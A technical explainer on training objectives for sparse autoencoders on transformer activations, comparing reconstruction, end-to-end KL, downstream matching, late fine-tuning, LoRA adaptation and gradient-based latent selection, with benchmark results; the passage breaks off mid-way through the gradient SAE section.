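# Training objectives beyond reconstruction for sparse autoencoders on transformer activations

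## What a sparse autoencoder learns from reconstruction alone

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained neural networks compute their outputs, use SAEs mostly on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. They hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as text in Korean or a word that begins with S. The standard SAE is trained to reconstruct a vector from inside the model after passing it through a sparse code. Other training objectives can require that the model's output stay the same, that the code predict what a layer will do to its input, or that the code vary smoothly along the text. Researchers might consider these because a good copy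 of a vector may reveal little about how the model produced that vector or how the vector affects later layers.

### Activations, and why single neurons are hard to read

A transformer keeps one running vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its text. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which depends only on the token itself. Each layer has two blocks, which each take the vector as input and add their output back to it. The attention block copies parts of the vectors at earlier positions into the current one. The MLP block, a feed-forward network with one hidden row of neurons, acts on each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream and describe it as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Its value at layer $l$ and token $t$, written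 $x_{l,t}$, is an activation, a list of $d$ numbers, with $d = 768$ in GPT-2 small.

The individual numbers in that list need not mean anything, because one could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. MLP neurons seem more likely to be interpretable, since each has its own nonlinearity, but they are hard to interpret too. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

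The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) developed in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If most features of text are absent most of the time, a network can represent many more features than it has dimensions by giving each its own direction, with some interference between them. Each neuron then takes part in many features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, attributes superposition to permissive architectures and does not regard it as inevitable, so it may be possible to build models without it. Bricken and colleagues had tried roughly this, even with models that had only one neuron active at a time, and still got neurons with mixed meanings.

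Bricken and colleagues use a small calculation to explain why next-token loss can favour a neuron that mixes features. In their example, four mutually exclusive features are equally likely, each determines the next token, and a single neuron is either on or off. If the neuron fires on only the first feature, the average next-token loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires on two of the four, the loss is lower, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. They argue that squared error, which SAEs use as their reconstruction loss, need not favour mixing in this way. This is an advantage of reconstruction that objectives built on next-token probabilities do not automatically share.

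### Encoder, decoder and sparsity

An SAE has $m$ latents, with $m$ larger than $d$, often many times larger. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from their 512 neurons. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder computes the code $z$ and the decoder turns it back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

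$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, the vector that the latent adds to $\hat{x}$ in proportion to $z_i$. Without a further constraint the problem would be trivial, since $m$ directions can rebuild a $d$-dimensional vector in endless ways. Sparsity singles out the ways that use few directions. The original loss enforces it with an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' absolute values:

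$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between a good copy and a short code. (The decoder directions must keep a fixed length, or the SAE could evade the penalty with tiny latents and huge directions.)

The L1 penalty has a known side effect, shrinkage. Suppose one latent with a unit-length direction has to reproduce a component of size $a$. Minimising $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives $z = a - \lambda/2$, so the latent comes out too small whenever it is active. Gao and colleagues avoid this with TopK, a rule that keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero:

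$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

One test for shrinkage froze the set of active latents in trained SAEs and re-optimised only their values. The values tended to rise in ReLU SAEs, as expected if training had shrunk them, but not in TopK SAEs. Re-optimising closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two, so TopK's advantage has other causes as well.

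*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, covers the main alternatives. A Gated SAE decides separately which latents are active and how strong they are. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero when it falls below a learned threshold. BatchTopK limits the total number of active latents across a batch, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. Whatever the rule, large dictionaries tend to contain many dead latents, which never activate. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to model the remaining error.

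### The basic metrics

Three numbers recur in almost every comparison of SAEs. L0 is the average number of active latents per token. Explained variance compares the squared error with that of a trivial predictor that always returns the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

The cross-entropy gap measures how replacing an activation with $\hat{x}$ affects the model's behaviour. The later layers run on $\hat{x}$, and the gap is the resulting rise in next-token loss. The KL divergence between the output distributions with and without the replacement is a related measure that uses the probabilities of all tokens, not only the one that came next.

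Many papers convert the gap in loss into "loss recovered", a scale on which 0 means that the reconstruction does no better than a vector of zeros and 1 means that it does no damage. This scale makes reconstructions look better than they are, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. The largest SAE of Gao and colleagues recovers 98.2% of the loss when inserted into GPT-4, but the resulting next-token loss is about what one would expect from a model with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Explained variance can also mislead. An infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could give each possible activation its own latent, which would make the reconstruction perfect but uninformative.

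Artificial data lets researchers compare the learned directions with the true ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues report one such test with 128 known features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them at $k = 20$ but only 23.4% at $k = 50$. A larger $k$ makes reconstruction easier, so reconstruction error alone would not have revealed this drop.

The true features of real language models are unknown, and the closest thing to a common standard for evaluating sparse autoencoders is the set of eight measures in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025).

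| Measure | What the test does |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Insert the reconstruction and compare next-token loss with the original model and with zeroed activations |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a latent, then predict from the description which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Classify a known concept, such as sentiment, from one or a few latents |
| Feature absorption | Look for gaps in a general latent ("starts with S") where a more specific latent has taken over |
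| RAVEL | Change one attribute of an entity (Paris is in Japan) and check that others (people there speak French) survive |
| Unlearning | Suppress latents tied to hazardous biology and check what knowledge goes and what stays |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Delete latents for an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a biased classifier of professions |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Delete latents for one class and check that only that class's classifier suffers |

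Sparsity itself produces absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so a code with one latent for "pig" and another for "mammal except pigs" needs fewer active latents than a code in which a "pig" latent and a general "mammal" latent both fire on pigs. The first code is also harder to interpret.

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven kinds and found that a better trade-off between L0 and reconstruction did not reliably improve scores on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which organise the dictionary in nested levels from general to specific, reconstruct slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual L0 values. Simple non-SAE baselines beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks, and its labelled concepts cover only a small fraction of any dictionary's latents. Only three of the eight measures (loss recovered, RAVEL and unlearning)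 pass a changed activation through the rest of the model. The other five depend on the activations, the latents and any classifier or describer the tester adds.

### What the reconstruction loss leaves out

The reconstruction loss $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$ does not involve the later layers. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their method looks only for a sparse decomposition and does not use a direction's effect on the output. They see an advantage in this, because the effects on the output can then serve as an independent check. Training an SAE on those effects removes at least part of that check.

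A toy example shows the problem this omission can cause. Suppose an activation varies independently along two perpendicular directions, A and B, with a mean of zero along each. A has variance 9, and each unit of A changes the model's output by 0.1. B has variance 1, and each unit of B changes the output by 2. A and B affect separate parts of the output, and the SAE has only one latent, which for simplicity can be positive or negative.

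- If the latent keeps A, the SAE loses B. The expected squared reconstruction error is 1, and the squared output error is $2^2 \times 1 = 4$.
- If the latent keeps B, the SAE loses A. The reconstruction error is 9, and the output error is $0.1^2 \times 9 = 0.09$.

Reconstruction therefore keeps A, which explains 90% of the variance in the activations but preserves only about 2% of the variation in the output. A loss on the output keeps B instead. In general, reconstruction ranks directions by their variance $\sigma^2$, and an output loss ranks them by $g^2\sigma^2$, where $g$ is a direction's effect on the output per unit. The two rankings agree when $g$ is about the same for all directions. Whether this is true in a real transformer has to be measured.

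In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found a direction much like A in GPT-2 small. Activations just before layer 10 vary most along this direction, which nearly matches the direction of the huge outlier activations at the first token of each text. At all other tokens, they replaced the component along this direction with its value from another text. This changed the model's output by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than the same swap along any other of the 30 leading directions. A standard SAE still reproduced the component faithfully. On a two-dimensional map of decoder directions, it had 593 latents in a cluster pointing away from that direction, while an SAE trained partly on the model's output had 2. These counts come from one layer of one small model, and the cluster's border was drawn from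 a visualisation, so they illustrate how an SAE can waste capacity but don't estimate how much SAEs waste overall.

The toy result may depend on the shortage of latents, since an SAE with a second latent would keep both directions. Braun and colleagues similarly concede that if activations consisted of a small, fixed set of features, reconstruction would find all of them, including the important ones. But larger dictionaries also show feature splitting, where several more specific latents replace one, so the extra latents may represent finer distinctions within A before any represent B. The limit on active latents per token also applies however wide the dictionary is.

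Gao and colleagues found that when dictionaries grow at a fixed L0, the KL divergence and the cross-entropy gap fall along with the squared error in a clean power law. So within one training method, reconstruction and output quality mostly improve together, though changing $k$ after training can break this relation. The power law doesn't establish whether a different loss could reach the same output quality with fewer latents.

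The reconstruction loss also does not depend on which parts of the model produced an activation. For example, if the activation has a component of 3 along some direction, the embedding may have supplied all of it, or an MLP may have added 5 and a later attention head removed 2. Both cases give the same activation, and therefore the same latents and loss. Such removal probably happens in practice, since "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (Elhage et al., 2021) mentions neurons and heads that seem to delete what earlier layers wrote. Training the SAE on the output of a single block narrows the source down to that block, but the loss still does not use the block's input. A transcoder does use the input, because it is a sparse network trained to predict an MLP's output from its input.

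The loss also ignores the order of the text. An activation contains information about earlier words, carried there by attention, but the loss treats each activation as a separate data point. In practice, training also shuffles the activations; Karvonen and colleagues, for instance, draw them at random from a buffer of 250,000. The loss is the same whether a latent stays active through a paragraph or switches on and off from word to word, provided that each activation is reconstructed equally well and with equal sparsity.

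### Putting other targets in the same loss

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, divide SAE variants into those that change the architecture, such as TopK, and those that change the training strategy, such as end-to-end SAEs, which aim to keep the model's output the same. Most changes of objective fit one formula:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(y,\ \hat{y}(z)\big)\big] + \lambda\,\Omega(z)$$

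Here $y$ is a target, $\hat{y}(z)$ is a prediction of $y$ from the sparse code $z$, $D$ is a distance between them, and $\Omega$ is a sparsity penalty, which TopK SAEs omit. The standard SAE uses the input $x$ as the target and squared error as $D$. Some methods keep that target and add another term, such as a penalty on derivatives between latents.

Two families of targets are easy to confuse because papers may describe either as "dynamics". Layer dynamics are the changes from $x_{l,t}$ to $x_{l+1,t}$, at one token as depth increases. Token dynamics are the changes from $x_{l,t}$ to $x_{l,t+1}$, at one depth along the text. The transformer computes $x_{l+1,t}$ from $x_{l,t}$ and, through attention, from the activations at earlier tokens, so a model of layer dynamics can approximate a step that the transformer performs. The transformer does not compute $x_{l,t+1}$ from $x_{l,t}$, because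 within one pass over a text, information reaches the next token only through attention, which also moves it up at least one layer. A model of token dynamics therefore describes a regularity in how activations follow one another in text.

| Target or added term | What it adds to plain reconstruction |
|---|---|
| The model's next-token distribution | How later layers use a direction |
| Gradients, responses to interventions, or later text | Which changes to the activation matter, and for what |
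| An MLP's output, predicted from its input | The operation of one block |
| A penalty on derivatives between latents | How many input latents each output latent depends on |
| The activation at another layer, same token | The combined effect of the layers in between |
| The path of the activation over depth | Layer dynamics |
| The code or activation at a neighbouring token | Token dynamics |

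## Training against the model's output

An end-to-end SAE is trained to match the model's next-token distribution, so representing directions like A in the toy example does little to lower its loss. Braun and colleagues, who proposed the method, found that it preserves the model's output better than reconstruction training at the same sparsity, and later groups found the same in larger models. But other experiments recover much of this gain without changing any latents, which makes it harder to tell what the gain reveals about features.

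### One training step

A single step of end-to-end training goes like this:

1. Run the original model on a text and store its next-token distribution $y$ at every position.
2. Take the activation $x_l$ at the chosen layer and compute the SAE's output $\hat{x}_l$.
3. Put $\hat{x}_l$ in place of $x_l$ and run the remaining layers, which gives a new distribution $\hat{y}$.
4. Compute the KL divergence between $\hat{y}$ and $y$.
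5. Send the gradient back through the later layers to the SAE, and update only the SAE's weights.

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions give every token the same probability, and it grows as they become more different. The model's weights stay frozen because training could otherwise change the model to fit the SAE.

For a small error $e = \hat{x}_l - x_l$ at one token, a standard approximation gives the effect on the prediction at that token:

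$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(y) - y y^\top\big) J\, e$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian of the model's logits, the scores that it converts into probabilities, with respect to the activation. Plain reconstruction loss is $e^\top e$, which penalizes errors equally in every direction. The KL loss penalizes an error only to the extent that $J$ carries it through to the output, so an error that $J$ maps to zero adds nothing to the loss. The approximation fails for large errors, and end-to-end SAEs make large errors. Some methods use derivatives like those in $J$ only to choose which latents fire.

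### Three losses

Braun and colleagues compared three kinds of SAE, all with ReLU latents and an L1 penalty. The local SAE has the standard loss, squared reconstruction error plus the penalty. The pure end-to-end SAE drops reconstruction entirely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\|z\|_1$$

The downstream-matched SAE adds the squared error at all the later layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\|z\|_1 + \frac{\beta_l}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\|\hat{x}_k - x_k\|_2^2$$

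In these formulas, $\phi$ is the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ divided by the width of the residual stream, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\hat{x}_k$ is the activation at layer $k$ when the SAE's output replaces the activation at layer $l$. The coefficient $\beta_l$ weights the downstream matching term. Because the sum starts at $l+1$, the SAE can still leave out information that later layers don't use. But squared error at those layers again rewards explaining variance, and the paper acknowledges that this term may bring back some features of little functional importance.

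The experiments involved little tuning of the third loss. The KL term had a weight of 0.5, and $\beta_l$ was 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 of GPT-2 small but 0.05 at layer 10.

### Fewer latents for the same output

The main experiments used the residual stream of GPT-2 small before layers 2, 6 and 10. Each SAE started with 46,080 latents, 60 times the width of the stream, and trained on about 410 million tokens of web text. The table compares SAEs with similar cross-entropy gaps. "Alive" latents fired at least once in 500,000 tokens.

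| Layer | SAE | L0 | Alive latents | Cross-entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Local | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | Pure end-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | Downstream-matched | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | Pure end-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | Downstream-matched | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | Local | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | Pure end-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
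| 10 | Downstream-matched | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

The local SAE needs roughly twice as many active latents per token, or more. The SAEs in this comparison are not exactly matched on how much they damage the model's output. At layer 10 the local SAE damages it least, so its extra latents do reduce the damage there. Comparing SAEs at equal L0 avoids this problem. At layer 6, for L0 between 50 and 300, each type of end-to-end SAE had less than 45% of the local SAE's cross-entropy gap. A smaller set of runs on a one-million-parameter model trained on children's stories showed the same advantage.

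A weak baseline doesn't seem to explain this result. Braun and colleagues chose the architecture and training settings to suit the local SAE, and neither a dictionary of 76,800 latents nor twice the data noticeably improved it. The counts of alive latents are less reliable. Raising the learning rate reduced the count for every type of SAE, up to a point with little loss in performance, and runs with larger gradients tended to have fewer alive latents. At layer 6, the average gradient norm was 3.27 for the downstream-matched SAE and 0.12 for the local one. Some of the difference between 15,000 and 26,000 alive latents may therefore come from the optimisation and have little to do with which features matter.

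The output gain also carries over to larger models and to TopK SAEs. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) trained end-to-end SAEs with 64 active latents per token on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, as a baseline for their own method. With an ordinary TopK SAE inserted, Gemma reached a next-token loss of 2.60 after the SAE had trained for 59 hours. With the end-to-end SAE, it reached that loss after 37 hours and later 2.57, which the ordinary SAE never reached in its run.

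### Interpretability and the geometry of the dictionary

A better score on the output would be of little use if people could no longer interpret the latents. To test interpretability, Braun and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo explain a latent from the five examples that activated it most. GPT-3.5 Turbo then used the explanation to predict the latent's activations on 20 other strongly activating examples. They did this for about 200 latents per SAE and compared local SAEs with downstream-matched ones.

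At similar L0, average scores did not differ detectably at any of the three layers. At a similar cross-entropy gap, the downstream-matched latents scored higher by 0.08 at layer 2 and 0.10 at layer 6, with no clear difference at layer 10. The higher scores appear only when the downstream-matched SAE is also much sparser, so sparsity probably explains them better than the loss does. The test covers only strong activations, so a latent whose meaning is clear when it fires strongly but unclear when it fires weakly could still score well.

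The dictionaries differ more in their geometry. Local SAEs have more tightly clustered decoder directions, which suggests more feature splitting. At layer 6, the average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 0.04 higher in the local SAE than in the downstream-matched SAE, and 0.166 higher than in the pure end-to-end SAE. In one region of a two-dimensional map of the directions, the local SAE had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "directed by", while each downstream-matched latent there fired on "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. In another region, the downstream-matched SAE had 48 latents for line breaks and the marker between documents, while the local SAE had 2. So training on the output doesn't uniformly merge fine distinctions, and it seems to move latents from some distinctions to others.

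The comparison across random seeds matters most to anyone hoping to find a single correct set of features for a model. Two local SAEs trained from different seeds learned similar decoder directions, and so did two downstream-matched SAEs. Two pure end-to-end SAEs learned quite different directions, although their L0 and cross-entropy gaps were about the same. The KL loss therefore allows quite different dictionaries, as expected if errors in some directions barely increase it.

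### Restoring the output by another route

Different activations can lead to the same model output. An end-to-end SAE might therefore insert a vector that produces the right prediction through a transformation the model normally uses for something else, or doesn't use at all. The latents would then describe a computation that the original model never performs. Braun and colleagues raise this objection themselves and added downstream matching because of it.

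Their measurements confirm the worry about the pure end-to-end SAE. Inserting it at layer 6 moves the activations at every later layer much further from the originals than inserting a local SAE of equal output quality does. The inserted vector is also far too short, averaging 31% of the original length at layer 6 and 15% at layer 10 (excluding each text's first token), compared with 92% and 91% for the local SAE.

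A vector of the wrong length can still give the right output because GPT-2 normalises the residual stream before each block, so the next block receives the same input whether the vector has its full length or a third of it. But the block adds its output to the stream at the usual size. If the vector has 31% of its normal length, that output is about three times as large relative to the vector as it should be. Correcting for length made the end-to-end SAEs' later activations considerably more similar to the originals but did not change the ranking of the three types, so wrong lengths explain only part of the difference.

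Downstream matching greatly narrows the gap. The downstream-matched SAE's errors in later layers are nearly the same as the local SAE's, and at layer 6 it uses about half as many active latents. Its directions are also stable across seeds. If the activations at layer $l+1$ matched perfectly at every token, all later computation would be identical to the original, and any departure from the original computation would have to occur within a single layer.

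That single layer deserves a closer look, however. Write $B(x_l)$ for everything that the blocks of layer $l$ add to the stream. Then

$$\hat{x}_{l+1} - x_{l+1} = (\hat{x}_l - x_l) + \big(B(\hat{x}_l) - B(x_l)\big)$$

For the error to shrink from one layer to the next, the blocks must add something different from what they normally add, and the difference must cancel part of the original error. A poor match at the SAE's own layer followed by a good match downstream can therefore be a sign of an unusual computational path. The downstream-matched SAE reconstructs layer 6 worse than the local SAE does (its reconstructions have 56% of the original length) but nearly equals it in later layers. Cancellation could explain some of this, but both SAEs could also be causing errors in the later layers that are large compared with the difference between them at layer 6. Distances between activations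 can't distinguish these explanations, because they don't show which attention heads and neurons produced the activations.

Downstream matching brings the later activations about as close to the originals as a standard SAE does. This addresses the most serious version of the objection, where the SAE exploits a distant and irrelevant mechanism, but it does not guarantee that the next layer uses the inserted vector in the normal way.

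### How strongly the learned directions move the output

If end-to-end training finds functionally important directions, one might expect moving an activation along them to change the output more than moving it along a local SAE's directions. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this on the layer 6 SAEs. They took the decoder direction of a latent that was alive but inactive in the text, scaled it to various lengths, and added it to the activation. They measured the resulting KL divergence in the output over about 2 million tokens.

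At an L0 of about 30, the pure end-to-end latents had the least effect of the three types. For short pushes, local latents had more effect than downstream-matched ones, but the difference shrank as the pushes grew longer. Within each type, the latents of sparser SAEs had more effect. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that end-to-end directions are spread more evenly through activation space, and the model responds weakly to such directions. They also note that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may be unfair, because an end-to-end SAE preserves more of the output at the same L0.

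This result is also limited because the test measures the effect per unit of length, the $g$ of the earlier toy example. Under an output loss, a direction's value depends on $g^2\sigma^2$, so a direction with a modest effect per unit can still be valuable if the activation varies a lot along it. The experiment is consistent with the smaller cross-entropy gaps, but it counts against the idea that an end-to-end dictionary lists the directions to which the model is most sensitive.

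A companion experiment tested how moving activations along the SAEs' error directions affects the model's output. For local SAEs, the effect was about as large as that of moving along the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Wes Gurnee had earlier suggested that SAE errors are unusually harmful, but he compared them with uniformly random directions, to which the model is less sensitive. For end-to-end SAEs, the effect stayed small up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply (two real activations at this layer are on average about 82 apart). This fits the seed and length results, as end-to-end training steers errors into bounded regions where the output barely responds.

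### A short fine-tune at the end

End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training on GPT-2 small, and the difference can be much larger elsewhere. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) considers six SAEs at the middle layer of a model. Ordinary training needs one forward pass, which can stop at the SAEs' layer, and all six SAEs can share the resulting activations. End-to-end training needs two full forward passes and a backward pass for each SAE separately. Collecting activations can therefore take up to 48 times as much compute: a factor of 4 from the extra passes, 2 from running the whole model instead of half, and 6 from not sharing activations. End-to-end training also rules out shuffling activations from different texts, since the later layers need a whole text at once.

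Karvonen instead trains on reconstruction almost to the end and adds the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\Big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathrm{KL} + 10^{-8}}$$

The factor $\alpha$, recomputed for every batch, makes both terms the same size. Without it, one would have to tune the balance for each model and layer, because the raw losses can differ by a factor of 50 to 1,000. The optimiser has to treat $\alpha$ as a constant. Otherwise the second term would be another copy of the reconstruction loss, and the KL divergence would have almost no influence.

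The fine-tune cut the cross-entropy gap by 20–50%. On Gemma-2-2B, with TopK SAEs of 65,000 latents and 500 million training tokens in total, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at 40, 80 and 160 active latents, in about half the time. At 20 active latents it did worse and had not finished converging. At 160, training on reconstruction alone matched or slightly beat full end-to-end training, which suggests that the choice of loss matters less when more latents are active. "Full end-to-end training" here means KL plus reconstruction at the SAE's own layer from start to finish. None of Braun and colleagues' three losses uses this combination, so the method is closely related to theirs but not the same.

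Keeping the reconstruction term seems to have no downside. Fine-tuning on the KL divergence alone gave virtually the same validation loss but a much worse squared error. Evidently, reconstructions close to the original activation and others further away can have about the same output loss, and a reconstruction term is a simple way to favor the closer ones.

Results on SAEBench were mixed. ReLU SAEs improved on sparse probing and on RAVEL, which tests entity attributes, but got worse at spurious correlation removal. The changes for TopK SAEs were smaller and less consistent. They improved on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation but got worse on RAVEL and unlearning. Full end-to-end SAEs scored notably lower than the others on RAVEL, feature absorption, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, despite a similar cross-entropy gap.

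An audit of the benchmark gives reason to trust some of these results less. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal fail several reliability checks at their usual settings, and recommends against using them to evaluate SAEs. The remaining measures are noisier than researchers had assumed, and even the best one distinguishes poorly between variants of the same architecture. An SAE before and after a short fine-tune is such a pair of variants, so the small changes in the TopK SAEs could be mostly noise. The lower RAVEL and absorption scores of full end-to-end SAEs are harder to attribute to noise, though they too come from one set of runs.

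Karvonen suggests that unshuffled data may cause the lower scores. This seems doubtful, because all the SAEs in that comparison, including the one trained on reconstruction alone, used the same unshuffled texts in the same order. In a separate check on the fine-tune, raising the batch size from 2 texts to 32 made little difference to the scores. Karvonen also says that end-to-end latents may be truer to the model's computation but harder to interpret with current tests. Benchmark scores can't confirm or rule this out.

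McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) have since used this recipe in *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection that Google DeepMind (2025) released publicly in December 2025. It contains SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned "a select few" of these this way, with an extra coefficient for the relative weight of the KL term. Their evaluation doesn't compare results before and after fine-tuning, so the release shows that the method is practical at that scale but doesn't replicate the 20–50% figure.

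### Adapting the model to the SAE

Chen and colleagues turn the problem around by freezing the SAE and training the model. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds to a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ the product of two thin matrices:

$$\hat{h}(x) = W_0 x + A B x$$

If $A$ has $r$ columns, the addition can change the layer's output only within an $r$-dimensional space, and it has few parameters to train. The loss is again the KL divergence between the output distributions of the original model and the adapted model with the SAE inserted.

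On Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, 15 million tokens of this training closed 30–55% of the cross-entropy gap, with the largest effect on the larger models. The adapted Gemma-2-2B reached a loss of 2.57 in 12 hours, compared with 243 hours for the end-to-end SAE. On Llama-3.2-1B, however, the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss than the adapted model, and it may not have fully converged. The adaptation reduced loss on average but increased it on 37% of tokens.

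The method is most useful when researchers insert several SAEs at once, for example to trace how latents in one layer affect latents in another, because the SAEs' errors compound. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, adaptation reduced the next-token loss from 7.83 to 2.78.

This training also targets only the output, so the objection about unusual routes applies here too. Chen and colleagues found that adaptation brought the activations after the SAE slightly closer to those of the original model. This is reassuring, but the comparison is with an unadapted model that already had the SAE's errors in it. The more basic problem is that adaptation changes the model's weights. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed, but researchers would still have to show that a circuit found in the adapted model also exists in the original. Karvonen found that fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting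 all of the model's layers, and much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE. Fine-tuning the SAE is therefore the better choice for explaining the original model.

### What so small a correction says about the features

If reconstruction had led the SAE to the wrong features, one would expect the repair to take long training and large changes. Instead several small repairs each recover a good part of the gain:

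- A rank-2 adapter on the SAE's own weights gave more than half the benefit of the full fine-tune.
- A low-rank linear map or a small MLP between the SAE and the next layer gave about 60% of it.
- Among adapters on the model, training only the first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the benefit of training all the later layers.

The gains also overlap. When Karvonen added a linear map or an MLP to a fine-tuned SAE, the further improvement was minimal. This suggests that the methods all correct the same source of error, which is simple enough for any of them to fix.

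A map placed after the SAE receives only $\hat{x}$, which the latents determine completely, so it can't add information that the code $z$ lacks or change which inputs activate each latent. The same is true of adapters on the layers after a frozen SAE. In the toy example with directions A and B, such a map could amplify B if the reconstruction was too weak along it, but couldn't recover B if no latent carried it. So around 60% of the fine-tune's gain in that experiment required no new features, because the information was already in the code and the decoder passed it on in a form that the later layers used poorly.

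This weakens Braun and colleagues' inference from the smaller cross-entropy gaps that local SAEs must be learning features that are not maximally important. Local SAEs probably do learn some such features, given the cluster of 593 latents at layer 10 and the large difference in active latents per token. But a better readout of the same features can also reduce the gap. Braun and colleagues' SAEs used the L1 penalty, whose shrinkage leaves more to correct than TopK does, so a better readout may explain some of their gain.

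The loss still seems to matter for the features. At 20 active latents per token, the short fine-tune did worse than full end-to-end training, perhaps because such a sparse code has to leave more out, so the choice of what to keep matters more. Judging by their SAEBench scores, SAEs trained end to end from the start also seem to learn different features from fine-tuned ones, even when the cross-entropy gap is about the same. Together with the differences across seeds, this suggests that output quality only loosely constrains the dictionary. Fine-tuning at the end can achieve much of the reduction in the cross-entropy gap with little compute, but choosing between two dictionaries with the same gap requires other evidence, such as how changing individual latents affects the output.

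## Training on gradients, interventions and later text

KL training through the frozen model scores an SAE's reconstruction as a whole, so it doesn't separate the effects of individual latents. Gradient SAEs estimate each latent's effect and use the estimates to choose which latents fire. A loss developed on formal languages alters the sparse code during training and compares the model's outputs. Predictive Concept Decoders replace the frozen later layers with a second, trainable language model that predicts later text from the sparse code.

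### Choosing latents by their gradients

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, first checked how well the size of an error predicts its effect. They added random vectors to activations in GPT-2 and recorded the change in next-token loss. The length of the vector correlated only weakly with this change, and the effect of vectors of the same length could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on their direction. The gradient of the loss was a better predictor, especially in later layers and for small perturbations.

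A gradient SAE is a TopK SAE with a different rule for choosing the set $K$ of active latents:

$$K = \mathrm{TopK}\big(z + \beta\, z \odot |W_{\text{dec}}^\top \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x)|\big)$$

Here $z$ is the code before selection, $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the model's next-token loss as a function of the activation, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Entry $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}^\top \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x)$, written $s_i$ below, is the slope of the loss along latent $i$'s decoder direction. The latent's score is $z_i(1 + \beta|s_i|)$, where $z_i|s_i|$ estimates how much the loss would change if the latent were switched off.

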